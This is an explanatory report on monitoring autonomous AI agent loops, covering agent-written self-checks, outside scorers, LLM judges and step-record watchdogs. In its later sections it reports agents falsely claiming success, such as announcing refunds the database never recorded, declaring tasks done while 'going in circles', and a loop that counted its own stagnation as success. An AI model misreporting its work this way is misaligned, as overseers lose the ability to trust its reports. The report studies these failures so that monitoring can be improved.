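The gates should also reject all 21 bad signals, so a gate that rejected everything would get a perfect score. These canaries therefore could not expose the gate that counted "unverifiable" as "failed". The gates rejected every obvious canary in the early iterations, when this error was present. A true signal that the gate had trouble verifying would have exposed the error. The three simulated faults, which Roy added later, come closer to doing so, because the gates are supposed to mark the affected signals as unverifiable.

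Known-answer tests are also poor at detecting occasional crashes. If a scorer crashes at random on 30 percent of runs, a single test has a 70 percent chance of passing, and five tests have a 17 percent chance of all passing. Thirteen tests are needed to bring the chance of missing the fault below 1 percent. Counting missing scores would reveal the crashes sooner, provided the loop does not store those scores as zeros.

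A test sent directly to the scorer cannot show whether real results reach it. Edge's gates could handle every canary correctly while most of the agents never reached a gate. The test's expected answer can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming problems, are broken. If an agent writes both the scorer and the expected answers, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the test will pass.

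## Checks that agents write for their own programs: an experiment

An agent that writes its own tests may fail to test for what later goes wrong. In a November 2026 preprint, *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting measured how often this happens when only those tests can call the agent back to work.

Each agent in the experiment writes a program to do a task instead of doing the task itself. It runs the program, studies where it failed and revises it. A revision is kept only if the program then does the task better. The finished program chooses every action without calling a language model, so it runs fast and people can inspect its rules. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system from the same group, which worked the same way, produced a program that completed all 134 test games in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text.

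After the agent leaves, the improvement loop is stopped by design, and only an alarm starts the next round. If conditions change and the program begins to fail without raising an alarm, the next round never starts. The program would still send heartbeats, because it has neither crashed nor hung.

### Five tasks and a set of unannounced changes

Three of the five tasks are games. In Seaquest, an arcade game, a submarine collects divers and brings them to the surface before its oxygen runs out. Kangaroo is also an arcade game, and Craftax is an open-ended survival game. In the fourth task, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets every hour. In the fifth, AppWorld, the program writes a daily report in a collection of simulated apps for payments, email and music, and a day counts as a failure if its report contains any error.

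Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs behind the main results. Parts of the study were repeated with Claude Code and five models that anyone can download. The Codex programs did their tasks well. In service autoscaling, for instance, they met the target in about 15 of 16 hours, up from 0.7 before the improvement rounds.

Some of the program formats require the agent to write down what each rule assumes, such as how much oxygen an action uses, and to add code that checks each assumption at every step. Each check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. In most of the tasks, an assumption counts as broken if it has been contradicted at least three times and more often than it has been confirmed. A broken assumption raises an alarm for that episode, which is one game or one simulated day.

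The researchers then froze each program and changed something it might rely on. One change made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. Another made the payments app swap the sender and receiver of each transaction. Isolated AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes. The researchers kept a change only if there was evidence that the task could still be done.

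### Counting misses and repairs

Each case in the experiment is one program under one change, run for ten episodes. Let *J*₀ be the program's average score before the change and *J*₁ its average afterwards. The case is a failure if

*J*₁ < ½ *J*₀.

An independent evaluator supplies both scores, so the detectors don't affect what counts as a failure. A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes.

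In the repair study, Cao and colleagues called the agent that had written the program after every failure, including failures that raised no alarm. The agent had one session with a limited number of tool calls. It could run the program in the changed environment but was not told what had changed. A repair counted as successful if the revised program scored at least ½ *J*₀.

The two measurements together give the share of failures that a detector misses although the agent can repair them:

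*G* = (failures both missed and repaired) ÷ (all failures).

For example, the Codex autoscaling programs with checks had 25 failures. Their checks missed 16 and Codex repaired all 16, so *G* was 16/25, or 64 percent. If Codex had been able to repair only four of the 16, *G* would have been 16 percent and better checks would have helped much less, but the miss rate would have been the same.

### What the checks missed

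The program's own checks competed with two detectors that the researchers built. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when an episode's success count, such as the number of rescues, falls below half of the program's usual average. The *general monitor* learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes, for instance how often each kind of object appears or moves. It raises an alarm when a later episode leaves those ranges. The results for Codex programs with checks were:

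| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Outcome not visible | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule's figures are low partly because the rule closely resembles the definition of failure. The checks still look poor by comparison, since the agents could have written the same rule in one line and had just spent many rounds raising the number it is based on.

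Craftax is the one small exception. Its eight failures came from three programs, and those programs' checks also raised alarms in 32 percent of the changed cases where the program still worked. The general monitor's perfect result on Craftax is worthless because the monitor also raised alarms on 68 percent of days without any change.

Other agents did no better than Codex. The checks written by six other models missed 65 percent of failures in service autoscaling, and those written by three open models missed 82 percent in AppWorld. Further rounds of improvement helped somewhat in autoscaling, where the share of missed failures fell from 95 to 79 to 64 percent over three generations of programs, even though programs were selected only for their task score.

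A more sensitive alarm would not have solved the problem. When the researchers recalculated the Seaquest results so that a single contradiction raised the alarm, regardless of any confirmations, misses fell to 11 percent, but alarms in unchanged episodes rose from 21 to 79 percent. The checks produced contradictions in normal play too, so counting them could not separate good episodes from bad ones.

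### Codex could repair what its checks missed

When the researchers called Codex anyway, it repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include failures of programs in formats without checks, which could not raise an alarm. When only programs with checks are counted, *G* was 48, 64 and 89 percent in the three tasks, respectively.

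Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement after repair. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found that resampling alone rescued 16 percent of failed agent runs. But in Seaquest, the programs kept 5 percent of their original performance under the changes before repair and 81 percent after it, a far larger gain than chance would produce. The repairs were also specific, since repaired AppWorld programs did no better than before under the other changes.

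Codex did about as well after a bare alert as after a report of what the monitor had seen, so an alarm for such an agent doesn't need to diagnose the fault.

An alarm is not enough for weaker agents. In service autoscaling, *G* was 65 percent for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, but only 10 and 9 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, because most of their repairs failed. Calling such an agent unnecessarily can also do harm. In AppWorld, where these models repaired more, about a fifth of their sessions left a program that scored less than half as well as the original in the *unchanged* environment.

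### Noticing a change is easier than noticing a failure

The general monitor caught most failures in three tasks, but because it reacts to anything unusual, it also raised alarms in 52 to 69 percent of the changed cases in those tasks where the program still worked. The outcome rule did so in at most 11 percent.

The difference grows when most changes are harmless. In Seaquest, about a third of the changed cases were failures. If only one in twenty were, and each detector kept its measured rates, the general monitor would catch 95 percent of the failures and raise alarms in 69 percent of the harmless cases. Only 7 percent of its alarms would then concern a failure. The outcome rule would catch 93 percent of the failures and raise alarms in 11 percent of the harmless cases, so 31 percent of its alarms would concern a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for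 Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report a similar loss of precision in monitors that watch for agents giving up early. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review, not to replace it.

Engineers who maintain predictive models have the same difficulty, because the correct answers often arrive late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that methods that detect shifts in the incoming data raise false alarms when a shift is harmless. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing an observed shift in data with known answers and measuring the model's performance on it. This is a known-answer test adapted to the observed shift. An autonomous loop could run one when a general monitor raises an alarm, before starting a repair session.

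Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says that a monitoring system must identify both what is broken (the symptom) and why (the cause). The agents' checks mostly concerned possible causes, such as a control that stops working, and a list of causes is never complete. The outcome rule needs no such list because it checks for the symptom. However, it requires an outcome that the program can detect, and an AppWorld program cannot detect whether its report is correct.

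Codex could draw this distinction in hindsight. Given eight unlabelled recordings of its own program, it had to decide for each whether the environment had changed and whether the program was failing. It reported a change in all 120 Seaquest episodes with harmful changes and in none of the 80 unchanged ones. It judged the program to be failing in 94 percent of the episodes with harmful changes, but in only 9 percent of those with harmless changes.

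### A correct check that never gave a verdict

One of the Seaquest programs shows how a check can be correct but useless. One assumption behind the program's rule for pursuing a visible diver is that reaching the diver adds one to the number on board. Once the submarine overlaps the diver, the check tests whether the number has risen. It returns no result before then, so it can't detect that the submarine is failing to reach the diver.

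In one change, any diver within 40 pixels of the submarine turns and swims away. The program keeps pursuing divers but never reaches one, so the check never has anything to test. Steering and firing work as before, and actions use the same amount of oxygen, so the other assumptions still hold. The program completed 3.6 rescues per episode before the change and none after it. Its checks raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes, while the general monitor raised one in all ten because the number of divers on board had stopped changing at its usual rate.

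A condition that tests an event gives no result when the event stops happening. OpenClaw's failure counter and Prometheus rules about missing measurements both have this weakness.

There is a mathematical limit on what any check can detect from the data it reads. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probability distributions of those data in healthy and failing runs. A detector raises an alarm for some set *A* of possible readings, so it catches failures at the rate *P*₁(*A*) and raises false alarms at the rate *P*₀(*A*). The *total variation distance* between the two distributions, written TV, is the largest possible difference between *P*₁(*A*) and *P*₀(*A*) over all sets *A*. Therefore

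detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV.

If the data look the same in healthy and failing runs, the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero, and no alarm rule can catch failures at a higher rate than it raises false alarms. If TV is 0.3, a detector that raises false alarms in 5 percent of healthy runs can catch at most 35 percent of failures. A detector can exceed this limit only by reading different data.

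Cao and colleagues tested this by leaving each program unchanged and adding *relations* to its checks. Each relation compares one statistic of one recorded variable with its normal range. When they chose relations known to respond to the change in question, misses fell from 52 to 4 percent in Seaquest and from 65 to 4 percent in service autoscaling, where this test pooled the programs of all seven models. With the same number of unrelated relations, misses were still 50 and 63 percent. In practice, the change isn't known in advance, but randomly chosen relations worked as well if there were enough of them. In Seaquest, eight random relations cut misses to 25 percent, and 32 cut them to 4 percent. A failing game apparently looks unusual in so many ways that a large enough set of random relations detects at least one.

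Another remedy uses the existing checks like a dead man's switch. If a check normally confirms its assumption hundreds of times and then stops, that is a sign of trouble. The researchers learned how often each Seaquest check was normally confirmed and contradicted, and raised an alarm when these counts left their usual ranges. This missed 15 percent of failures, compared with 61 percent when they used contradictions alone, at a false alarm rate of about 4 percent. They had picked the settings on the same data, which makes this result look better than it should. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11 to 20 percent of the failures of other Codex programs, but 48 percent for the six other models. The method's main drawback is that it needs a set of normal episodes to learn from.

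### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions presented the checks as part of playing well. They said that a broken assumption would switch off the rules that depend on it, but not that the program would later run alone or that an alarm would call its author back.

The researchers added one paragraph to the instructions for 16 new Codex programs, saying that the game might change without notice, that nobody would be watching, and that only a broken assumption could call the agent back. The checks in these *informed* programs missed 6 percent of failures, compared with 69 percent for 16 new programs written under the standard instructions. The informed programs' checks raised alarms in 10 percent of unchanged episodes, compared with 6 percent for the standard programs.

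All 16 informed programs included a deadline for progress, which none of the standard programs had. One, for example, required a full delivery of six divers within a certain time of the previous one. Without these deadlines, the informed programs would have missed 70 percent of failures, because their checks on steering, oxygen and pickup were no better than those in the standard programs. Codex had in effect added a watchdog timer that restarts only after a successful rescue. The deadlines also caused most of the false alarms, because the timer sometimes runs out during a slow but healthy game.

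In AppWorld, the miss rate fell from 95 percent to zero. The informed programs obtained the same information in two ways and compared the answers, for instance by requesting a filtered list and also filtering the full list themselves. A deadline would not have helped, because the program produces a report on time whether or not it is correct. The comparisons made the programs about three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96 percent of unchanged days instead of 100 percent. Although the programs detected all 122 failures, the miss rate is uncertain because only eight of the changes caused those failures. Its 95 percent interval reaches up to 37 percent.

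It is less clear that knowing the *purpose* made the difference. The standard AppWorld instructions already said that nobody would check the report and that a false assumption would raise an alarm. The new paragraph also told the agent to write assumptions that break whenever the program can no longer achieve its goal, "whatever the reason", which nearly specifies the missing check. Testing the purpose and this instruction in separate versions could distinguish their effects.

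Either way, Codex had the ability but did not use it until prompted. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize the real problem in a professional task, similarly found that models could explain the relevant concept when asked but failed to apply it on their own. The best model met the essential criteria in only 27.9 percent of tasks.

The paragraph did not help the open models much. In AppWorld, the share of failures missed fell from 94 percent without the paragraph to 84 percent with it for Qwen3.8-27B, but rose from 51 to 87 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and from 86 to 100 percent for gemma-4-31B. Mistral's 51 percent does not indicate better checks, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed.

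Other instructions worked less well, even with Codex. When the researchers asked Codex for a separate monitor after the program was finished, the monitor missed 25 percent of the Seaquest failures and raised alarms in about 1 percent of unchanged episodes. When they asked it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8 percent of unchanged episodes. If a monitor checked 500 independent ranges, each with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in a normal episode, it would raise a false alarm in 99 percent of normal episodes.

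The researchers then told Codex to keep only ranges that also held in normal episodes it had set aside. The alarm rate stayed at 99.6 percent, although every monitor had passed its final test, typically on six episodes. All of these monitors raised alarms in at least 90 percent of normal episodes. Such a monitor would pass a test on six new normal episodes at most once in a million attempts, so the test episodes had probably influenced the ranges.

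Examples of real failures can help agents write better monitors. With up to three recordings of its program failing, Codex wrote monitors that missed 19 percent of failures under other changes, compared with 28 percent without the recordings. The registered analysis counts three interrupted sessions as monitors that never raise an alarm, which reduces the gain to 4 percentage points, and it could be zero. Dubey had a clearer success with checks written after inspecting one model's failures. Applied unchanged to another model on the same kind of task, they caught all 110 failures. They raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs, but ten runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

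### What a late call costs

A missed failure costs more the longer the program runs. To measure this, Cao and colleagues replayed recorded episodes as ten-day deployments in which the environment changes before day 4. A detector could call the agent once, at the end of the first day with an alarm, and the repaired program took over the next morning. The value of a deployment is its total task success divided by what the original program would have achieved without the change. For failing programs with checks, the averages were:

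| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The AppWorld column, which uses the 16 new standard programs, is easy to verify by hand. A program that works on days 1 to 3, fails on day 4 and works again from day 5 succeeds on nine days out of ten, which gives 0.90. The informed programs reached 0.90 with their own checks.

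The speed of the alarm mattered more than the quality of the repairs. When the programs' own checks triggered repairs, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer raised the value by only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling. In Seaquest, acting on the general monitor's alarm one day late lowered the value by 0.05, two days late by 0.14 and three days late by 0.21.

False alarms also lowered the value, because each deployment allowed only one call to the agent. In the 61 failing Seaquest deployments, the checks called the agent after the change in 15, before it in 24, and never in 22. If false alarms had not used up the call, the value would have risen from 0.46 to 0.60, still well below the general monitor's 0.81.

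Repair sessions also take time and money, about 42 minutes each for Codex in service autoscaling. For that task, the researchers could include deployments in which the program kept working. Across all 48 deployments, the general monitor had a value of 0.89 and called the agent in 83 percent, while the checks had a value of 0.74 and called it in 42 percent. Deducting one day of full task success for each session lowers the values to 0.81 and 0.70. The general monitor remains ahead until the deduction reaches 3.7 days per session, although its calls in the deployments that needed no repair are then a net loss.

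An alternative, having a language model read the daily figures and decide when to call, did poorly. GLM-5.2, which had written none of the programs, received hourly summaries of ten normal days and of the deployment so far. In 57 percent of the failing Codex deployments it reported a change before there was one, and the value was 0.55. This was one model with extended reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about AI watchdogs in general. It does suggest that a watchdog like Gas Town's Boot needs testing against a simple rule, since an alarm that went off when a day's success fell below half that of the preceding days had a value of 0.82.

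### How far the results reach

The researchers induced every failure, and five of the 25 changes in the main Seaquest set caused 187 of its 295 failures. Two of those five, the fleeing divers and a change that lets torpedoes destroy divers, account for 34 of the 87 failures that the checks missed. Without these two, the share of misses would fall from 52 to 41 percent.

The uncertainty is correspondingly large. When the researchers pooled all standard programs with checks and resampled both programs and changes, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate ran from 40 to 83 percent in Seaquest, 44 to 83 percent in service autoscaling and 8 to 100 percent in Kangaroo. AppWorld's interval, 73 to 93 percent, was the only one entirely above 50 percent.

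In the AppWorld experiment, the first definition of failure that the researchers had fixed in advance produced no failures, and the second produced 18, fewer than the 20 they required. After seeing these results, they chose a third definition, registered it in writing before collecting new data, and tested 16 new programs. The programs' checks missed 95 percent of 112 failures. This replication rules out the possibility that the third definition just happened to suit the first programs, but it used the same twelve changes, so it does not show whether the result holds for others.

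Codex sessions also wrote the blind changes, which might have made them unusually easy for Codex-written programs to anticipate. The results from the nine changes that the developers wrote themselves are evidence against this. Under those changes, the informed Seaquest checks missed 4 percent of failures, and the standard checks missed 38 percent.

Of the study's 120 registered predictions, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 remained undetermined, and one held for four of five models. The researchers wrongly predicted that informed checks would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld. Other failed predictions concern the general monitor, whose first two versions missed 42 and 20 percent of Seaquest failures before the researchers revised it. The monitor behind the later Seaquest results was therefore developed on that game, using normal episodes that the agents' checks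 never had. The replays rearrange recorded sessions, and nobody has yet tried an improvement loop that selects programs by how well they detect failures.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automatic checks. People found about 70 percent of its silent failures by looking at its output, while the tests and health checks kept passing during most incidents. This evidence comes from one researcher's account of one system, and the count can only include failures that somebody eventually noticed.

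## Loops that keep running without making progress

An agent can answer every wake-up turn and still do nothing useful. *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* is a developer's account of letting an AI agent run a whole project during the Solana OpenClaw agent hackathon, a programming contest. At each wake-up turn, the agent was supposed to check announcements and the forum, build, commit its code and write down what it had learned. This worked for a while, and the agent chose an idea and added features. Later it only checked the number of replies and the state of a poll, found nothing urgent and answered HEARTBEAT_OK. When the developer asked what it had been doing, it replied that it had made quick status checks and little else.

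A silent reply in OpenClaw can leave the owner unsure whether the scheduler has stopped. In this case, the scheduler, the agent and the reply all worked, so there was no fault for a watchdog for stopped loops to detect. The developer blames the instructions, which never defined what would make the project better. The agent had come to treat its task as checking whether anything had changed, and if nothing had, waiting was a correct response.

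Counting commits would have revealed this stall, because the agent was supposed to commit code as part of its cycle. But an agent can also commit trivial changes, which raise the count without advancing the project. Detecting that requires measuring the result the loop is meant to produce.

### Signups that the agent could not invent

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, built a loop in which they could measure real gains separately from the gains the agent reported. The agent's goal is to get more visitors to sign up for a service through a small web app. It can change the app's landing page, signup steps and text. No unit test can show in advance whether a change will increase signups.

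A separate program simulates the visitors. It calculates the probability of a signup from a weighted combination of four properties of the published app: whether the landing page has a clear button inviting visitors to act, how large the page is, how many steps signing up takes, and how long the text is. It then counts the signups in a fixed group of visitors. It uses the same random numbers for every count within a run, so the count can change only if the app changes.

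The agent had no access to the simulator, which ran in a separate container on a network with no route to the agent's. The simulator could read the folder with the published app but not write to it. Park and Choi tested this isolation by placing a secret string on the simulator's network. Before each run, they required that the host computer could fetch the string and that the agent could not, even when given the exact address. Scans of the agent's output and files after every round never found the string.

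In each round the agent proposed a change and a scorer accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and rejected ones were rolled back. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same throughout, while Park and Choi compared three scorers:

- **Self-approval** accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why.
- **The judge**, a stronger model, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions. It did not receive the signup counts.
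- **The outside scorer**, a separate process, accepted a change only if the simulator counted more signups than before. It then told the agent the count and the size of the change.

### What each scorer let through

Each scorer was used in three runs of six rounds, for a total of 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, so its claims were no help in identifying the 56 percent of rounds in which signups stayed the same or fell.

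The app started with an average of 33.3 signups. The accepted changes below are totals for 18 rounds, calculated from the published averages, and the signups are averages over three runs:

| Scorer | Changes accepted | Accepted without a gain | Real improvements rejected | Best live version | Final live version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 signups | 76.7 signups |
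| Judge | 9 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 signups | 86.7 signups |
| Outside scorer | 8 | 0%, by design | 0%, by design | 113.0 signups | 113.0 signups |

In the first three rounds of one run under self-approval, the agent removed unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page with a clear button and dropped a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104. It then added text about the service's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial. These are standard ways to win customers, and the agent expected each to help, but signups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The loop still recorded all six changes as improvements. Across the three runs, such declines erased 19 percent of the best level reached.

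The judge was stricter, but the published rates imply that four of the nine changes it accepted were losses and that it rejected three of the eight real improvements. With so few cases, its skill is hard to distinguish from luck. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would accept at least five of the eight improvements about 32 percent of the time.

The AI had sensible reasons for accepting a redesigned top section, which it judged to be a clean change that would make signing up easier. Signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The AI could have worked out the page's size from the files, but nothing it read showed how strongly size affected signups in this simulation.

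Some of the agent's "wrong" rejections may have been right. It refused to remove an email verification step because this would only add unverified accounts, but the simulator counted seven more signups. It also rejected rewrites that gained 15 and 16 signups because it suspected broken links. The simulator reads only four properties, and working links are not among them, so the signup count can't show whether the agent's suspicion was correct. An outside measurement guards against the agent's optimism, but it can still reward the wrong changes.

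Park and Choi acknowledge that the outside scorer's perfect figures are not evidence. By definition, it accepts only gains, so it can never accept a loss or make the live version worse. The informative results are the error rates of the other two scorers and the effects of changing the task or the feedback.

### Two tests of the explanation

If the judge failed because it lacked information, it should succeed when the files contain everything it needs. In a control task, success meant meeting five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors on this task. Self-approval still accepted changes without a gain half the time, because it never compared the work with the requirements. These changes were harmless additions made after the app already met all five requirements, whereas the useless changes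 in the main task reduced signups.

A flaw in an earlier version of the control task supports the same explanation. The software had cut off part of the judge's input, and 17 percent of the changes the judge accepted brought no gain. After Park and Choi supplied the complete files, the differences and the earlier verdicts, the figure fell to zero.

The outside scorer might also have helped by giving the agent numbers that showed it what worked. To test this, Park and Choi ran a version that returned only "accept" or "reject". Its three runs ended with 104, 104 and 122 signups, an average of 110.0. When the agent also received the numbers, the runs ended with 92, 117 and 130, an average of 113.0. Three runs of each are too few to rule out a moderate effect from the numbers, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from refusing to publish work that scored worse.

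One objection is that Park and Choi ensured the judge would lose by writing a simulator in which popular ideas often fail. They reply that such ideas often fail on real websites too, and cite research on controlled experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible brought no gain or did harm. That makes the direction of the result credible, but its size still depends on the weights they chose. They also never gave the judge the measured results of earlier changes, which might have helped it improve quickly, since it had only four properties to learn about.

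Park and Choi call their paper a preliminary draft and a pilot. It covers one open-ended task and one agent model, and they had not completed the procedure for fixing their plan in advance. They also changed the main definition to include losses. The original definition counted only accepted changes with a difference of exactly zero, which gives all three scorers an error rate of zero, because every useless change that self-approval and the judge accepted in the main task was a loss. Including losses is sensible, and the paper gives both results, but testing the new definition on new data would be more convincing.

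### Sixty-one rounds on a real website

Park and Choi ran the study because of an earlier case in which an autonomous loop ran a consumer web service for about six weeks. The loop evaluated its own rounds by whether they produced a new way of analysing the situation. It evaluated 57 of 61 rounds and accepted all 57. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings were at zero or flat. The loop detected that it was stagnating, but it recorded this as another new analysis, which counted as success.

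The operators then had a separate process check the real figures, and in the next rounds the loop moved from analysis to releasing changes. Park and Choi present this anonymous case only as motivation, since nothing in it isolates the cause of that shift. They also report no later rise in signups or visits, so the new activity may or may not have produced progress.

### Agents that report success after failing

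Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents, 1,730 of which failed, and compared the agents' claims with the actual state of the system. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. Agents made such false claims in 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's checks may not explain the whole gap.

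Advani also asked five models to judge from the transcripts which claims of success were false. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.83.

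This complicates Park and Choi's conclusion that the judge's source of information matters more than its quality. Advani's judges did poorly even with the tool results and the specification, so giving a judge the evidence helps only if the judge uses it. A long conversation with many database operations is also harder to check than five requirements for a web page, which are easy to check one by one.

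Agents that operate a desktop computer show the same pattern. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran one such agent on 361 tasks. It ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success and none by admitting failure, although it had a command for reporting failure. In one failed run, it wrote that it was "going in circles" before declaring the task done.

Agents also sometimes report less progress than they have made. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked customer-service agents to end every message with the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in 87 to 89 percent of reports after the task was finished, but in only 6 to 12 percent while it was under way. Most of the wrong reports named a stage that the agent had already left. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage in every report during the work, once the researchers had removed extra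 formatting. After completion it was right in only 48 percent of reports, and its errors described finished work as unfinished. A watchdog that relied on such reports would raise false alarms about tasks that were progressing or already done. Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not rely on the agent's reports alone to decide whether to continue or stop a task.

### A watchdog that reads the record of each step

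The record of what the agent did at each step is a third source of evidence, alongside the agent's claims and the final outcome. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a watchdog that reads this record without calling a second language model. Dubey tested it on 2,823 runs from 25 datasets. The paper describes 770 of these as live runs with real tools in one passage but describes all of them as live in another, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from live runs.

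The watchdog turns each step into a list of numbers. Some summarize the agent's text, others measure the model's uncertainty about its words, and the rest describe the action, including its type, its duration, the length of its output and any error. The watchdog learns only from healthy runs, so nobody has to collect and label failures first.

The more complex of the two main detectors is an echo-state network, which keeps a trace of earlier steps and predicts the next one. The difference between the prediction and what happens is the *surprise*, *z*, measured relative to healthy runs. The detector then adds up surprise over time:

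*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ).

Here *S*ₜ is the total after step *t*, and κ is a small amount subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up. The watchdog raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. With κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, to take invented numbers, a run whose surprise is 1 at every step gains 0.5 per step and sets off the alarm on the ninth. No single step would have looked alarming. (The full detector keeps separate totals for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and uses the highest.)

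Dubey set the threshold to limit false alarms to a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5 percent. To do this, Dubey ran the detector on healthy runs it had not learned from, noted the highest total in each, and picked a threshold that only that share of the totals exceeded. The false-alarm rate stays at that level only while healthy runs continue to look like the ones used to set the threshold.

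The simple detector has no memory of earlier steps. It measures how far a step lies from typical healthy steps, allowing for the way the measurements normally vary together. In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the complex detector's lead depended on how long the run continued after the fault began:

| Steps after the fault began | Lead of the complex detector in failures caught |
|---|---|
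| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The complex detector needs time to accumulate evidence. On two datasets with short runs, it ranked failures less well than a version of the simple detector that looks at the change from one step to the next. Many real failures may be too short for either detector. In a collection of agent runs from another project, 61 percent of failures ended within three steps of their onset. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the complex detector caught only 4.8 percent of failures there, about as many as random alarms would have caught under the same limit.

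The detector also exceeded its false-alarm budget when the agent's model changed. Dubey set it up on one model and then moved it to another doing the same tasks, where it raised alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Setting it up again on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885. A team that switches models therefore has to collect new healthy runs before it can trust the alarms, and the watchdog is weaker until then.

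Kumar and colleagues obtained similar results with a separate watchdog for their desktop agent. It caught 42 percent of failures with false alarms in 6.6 percent of successful runs, and half of its correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the run ended. In a comparison at similar false-alarm rates, it caught 41 percent of failures, compared with 34 percent for an alarm based only on the amount of text. It caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, because in those tasks the agent typically finished quickly, behaved normally and reported success. Replacing one part of the agent with a stronger model tripled the false alarms.

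### Runs that quietly gave up

Dubey also collected 30 runs without introducing any faults. Eleven failed, and in seven of these the agent stopped without giving an answer. The step-record detectors missed all seven because nothing unusual happened before the run ended. A check of about five lines of code caught them all and raised no false alarms. It tests only whether the last step is empty or is a tool call with no answer after it.

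Like a dead man's switch, the check reacts when something is missing. Seven cases is a small sample, and a check that catches only two thirds of such runs would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time.

That check would also have passed the hackathon agent, whose HEARTBEAT_OK was a complete answer, and every agent that falsely announced a refund. A stricter check has to be based on what the task requires. In a larger test, Dubey recalculated each answer's total from the tool results the agent had received, which caught 60 percent of failures. Also checking whether the agent had made every required call raised this to 96 percent, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The step-record watchdog caught 54 percent of the same failures and raised false alarms in 17 percent of healthy runs.

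Dubey had written those checks after inspecting failures in the same set of runs. On 120 new runs, they still caught 93 percent of failures, again without a false alarm. The method suits tasks with a fixed list of required steps. Nobody can write the whole list in advance for a loop that maintains a website or looks for a better algorithm, although a rule that every round must produce a commit or a test result would cover part of it.

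### Activity, completion and outcome

These signals answer different questions, and a loop can pass one kind of check while failing another:

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, growing logs, step records | Activity, and sometimes unusual behaviour | Normal-looking work that achieves nothing |
| A final answer, required calls, new files | Completion of a round | A complete answer that is wrong or useless |
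| Signups, database entries, measured speed | The outcome | Harm or benefit that the measurement leaves out |
| The agent's own report | What the agent claims | Whether the claim is true |

Some activity signals come close to measuring progress. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a detector for agents that repeat a command and get the same failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ending a loop when several rounds have changed nothing measurable, for instance when the last three outputs are identical. Both rules detect an agent that repeats itself but miss one that makes a slightly different useless change each time, so they would have missed the agent in Park and Choi's testbed.

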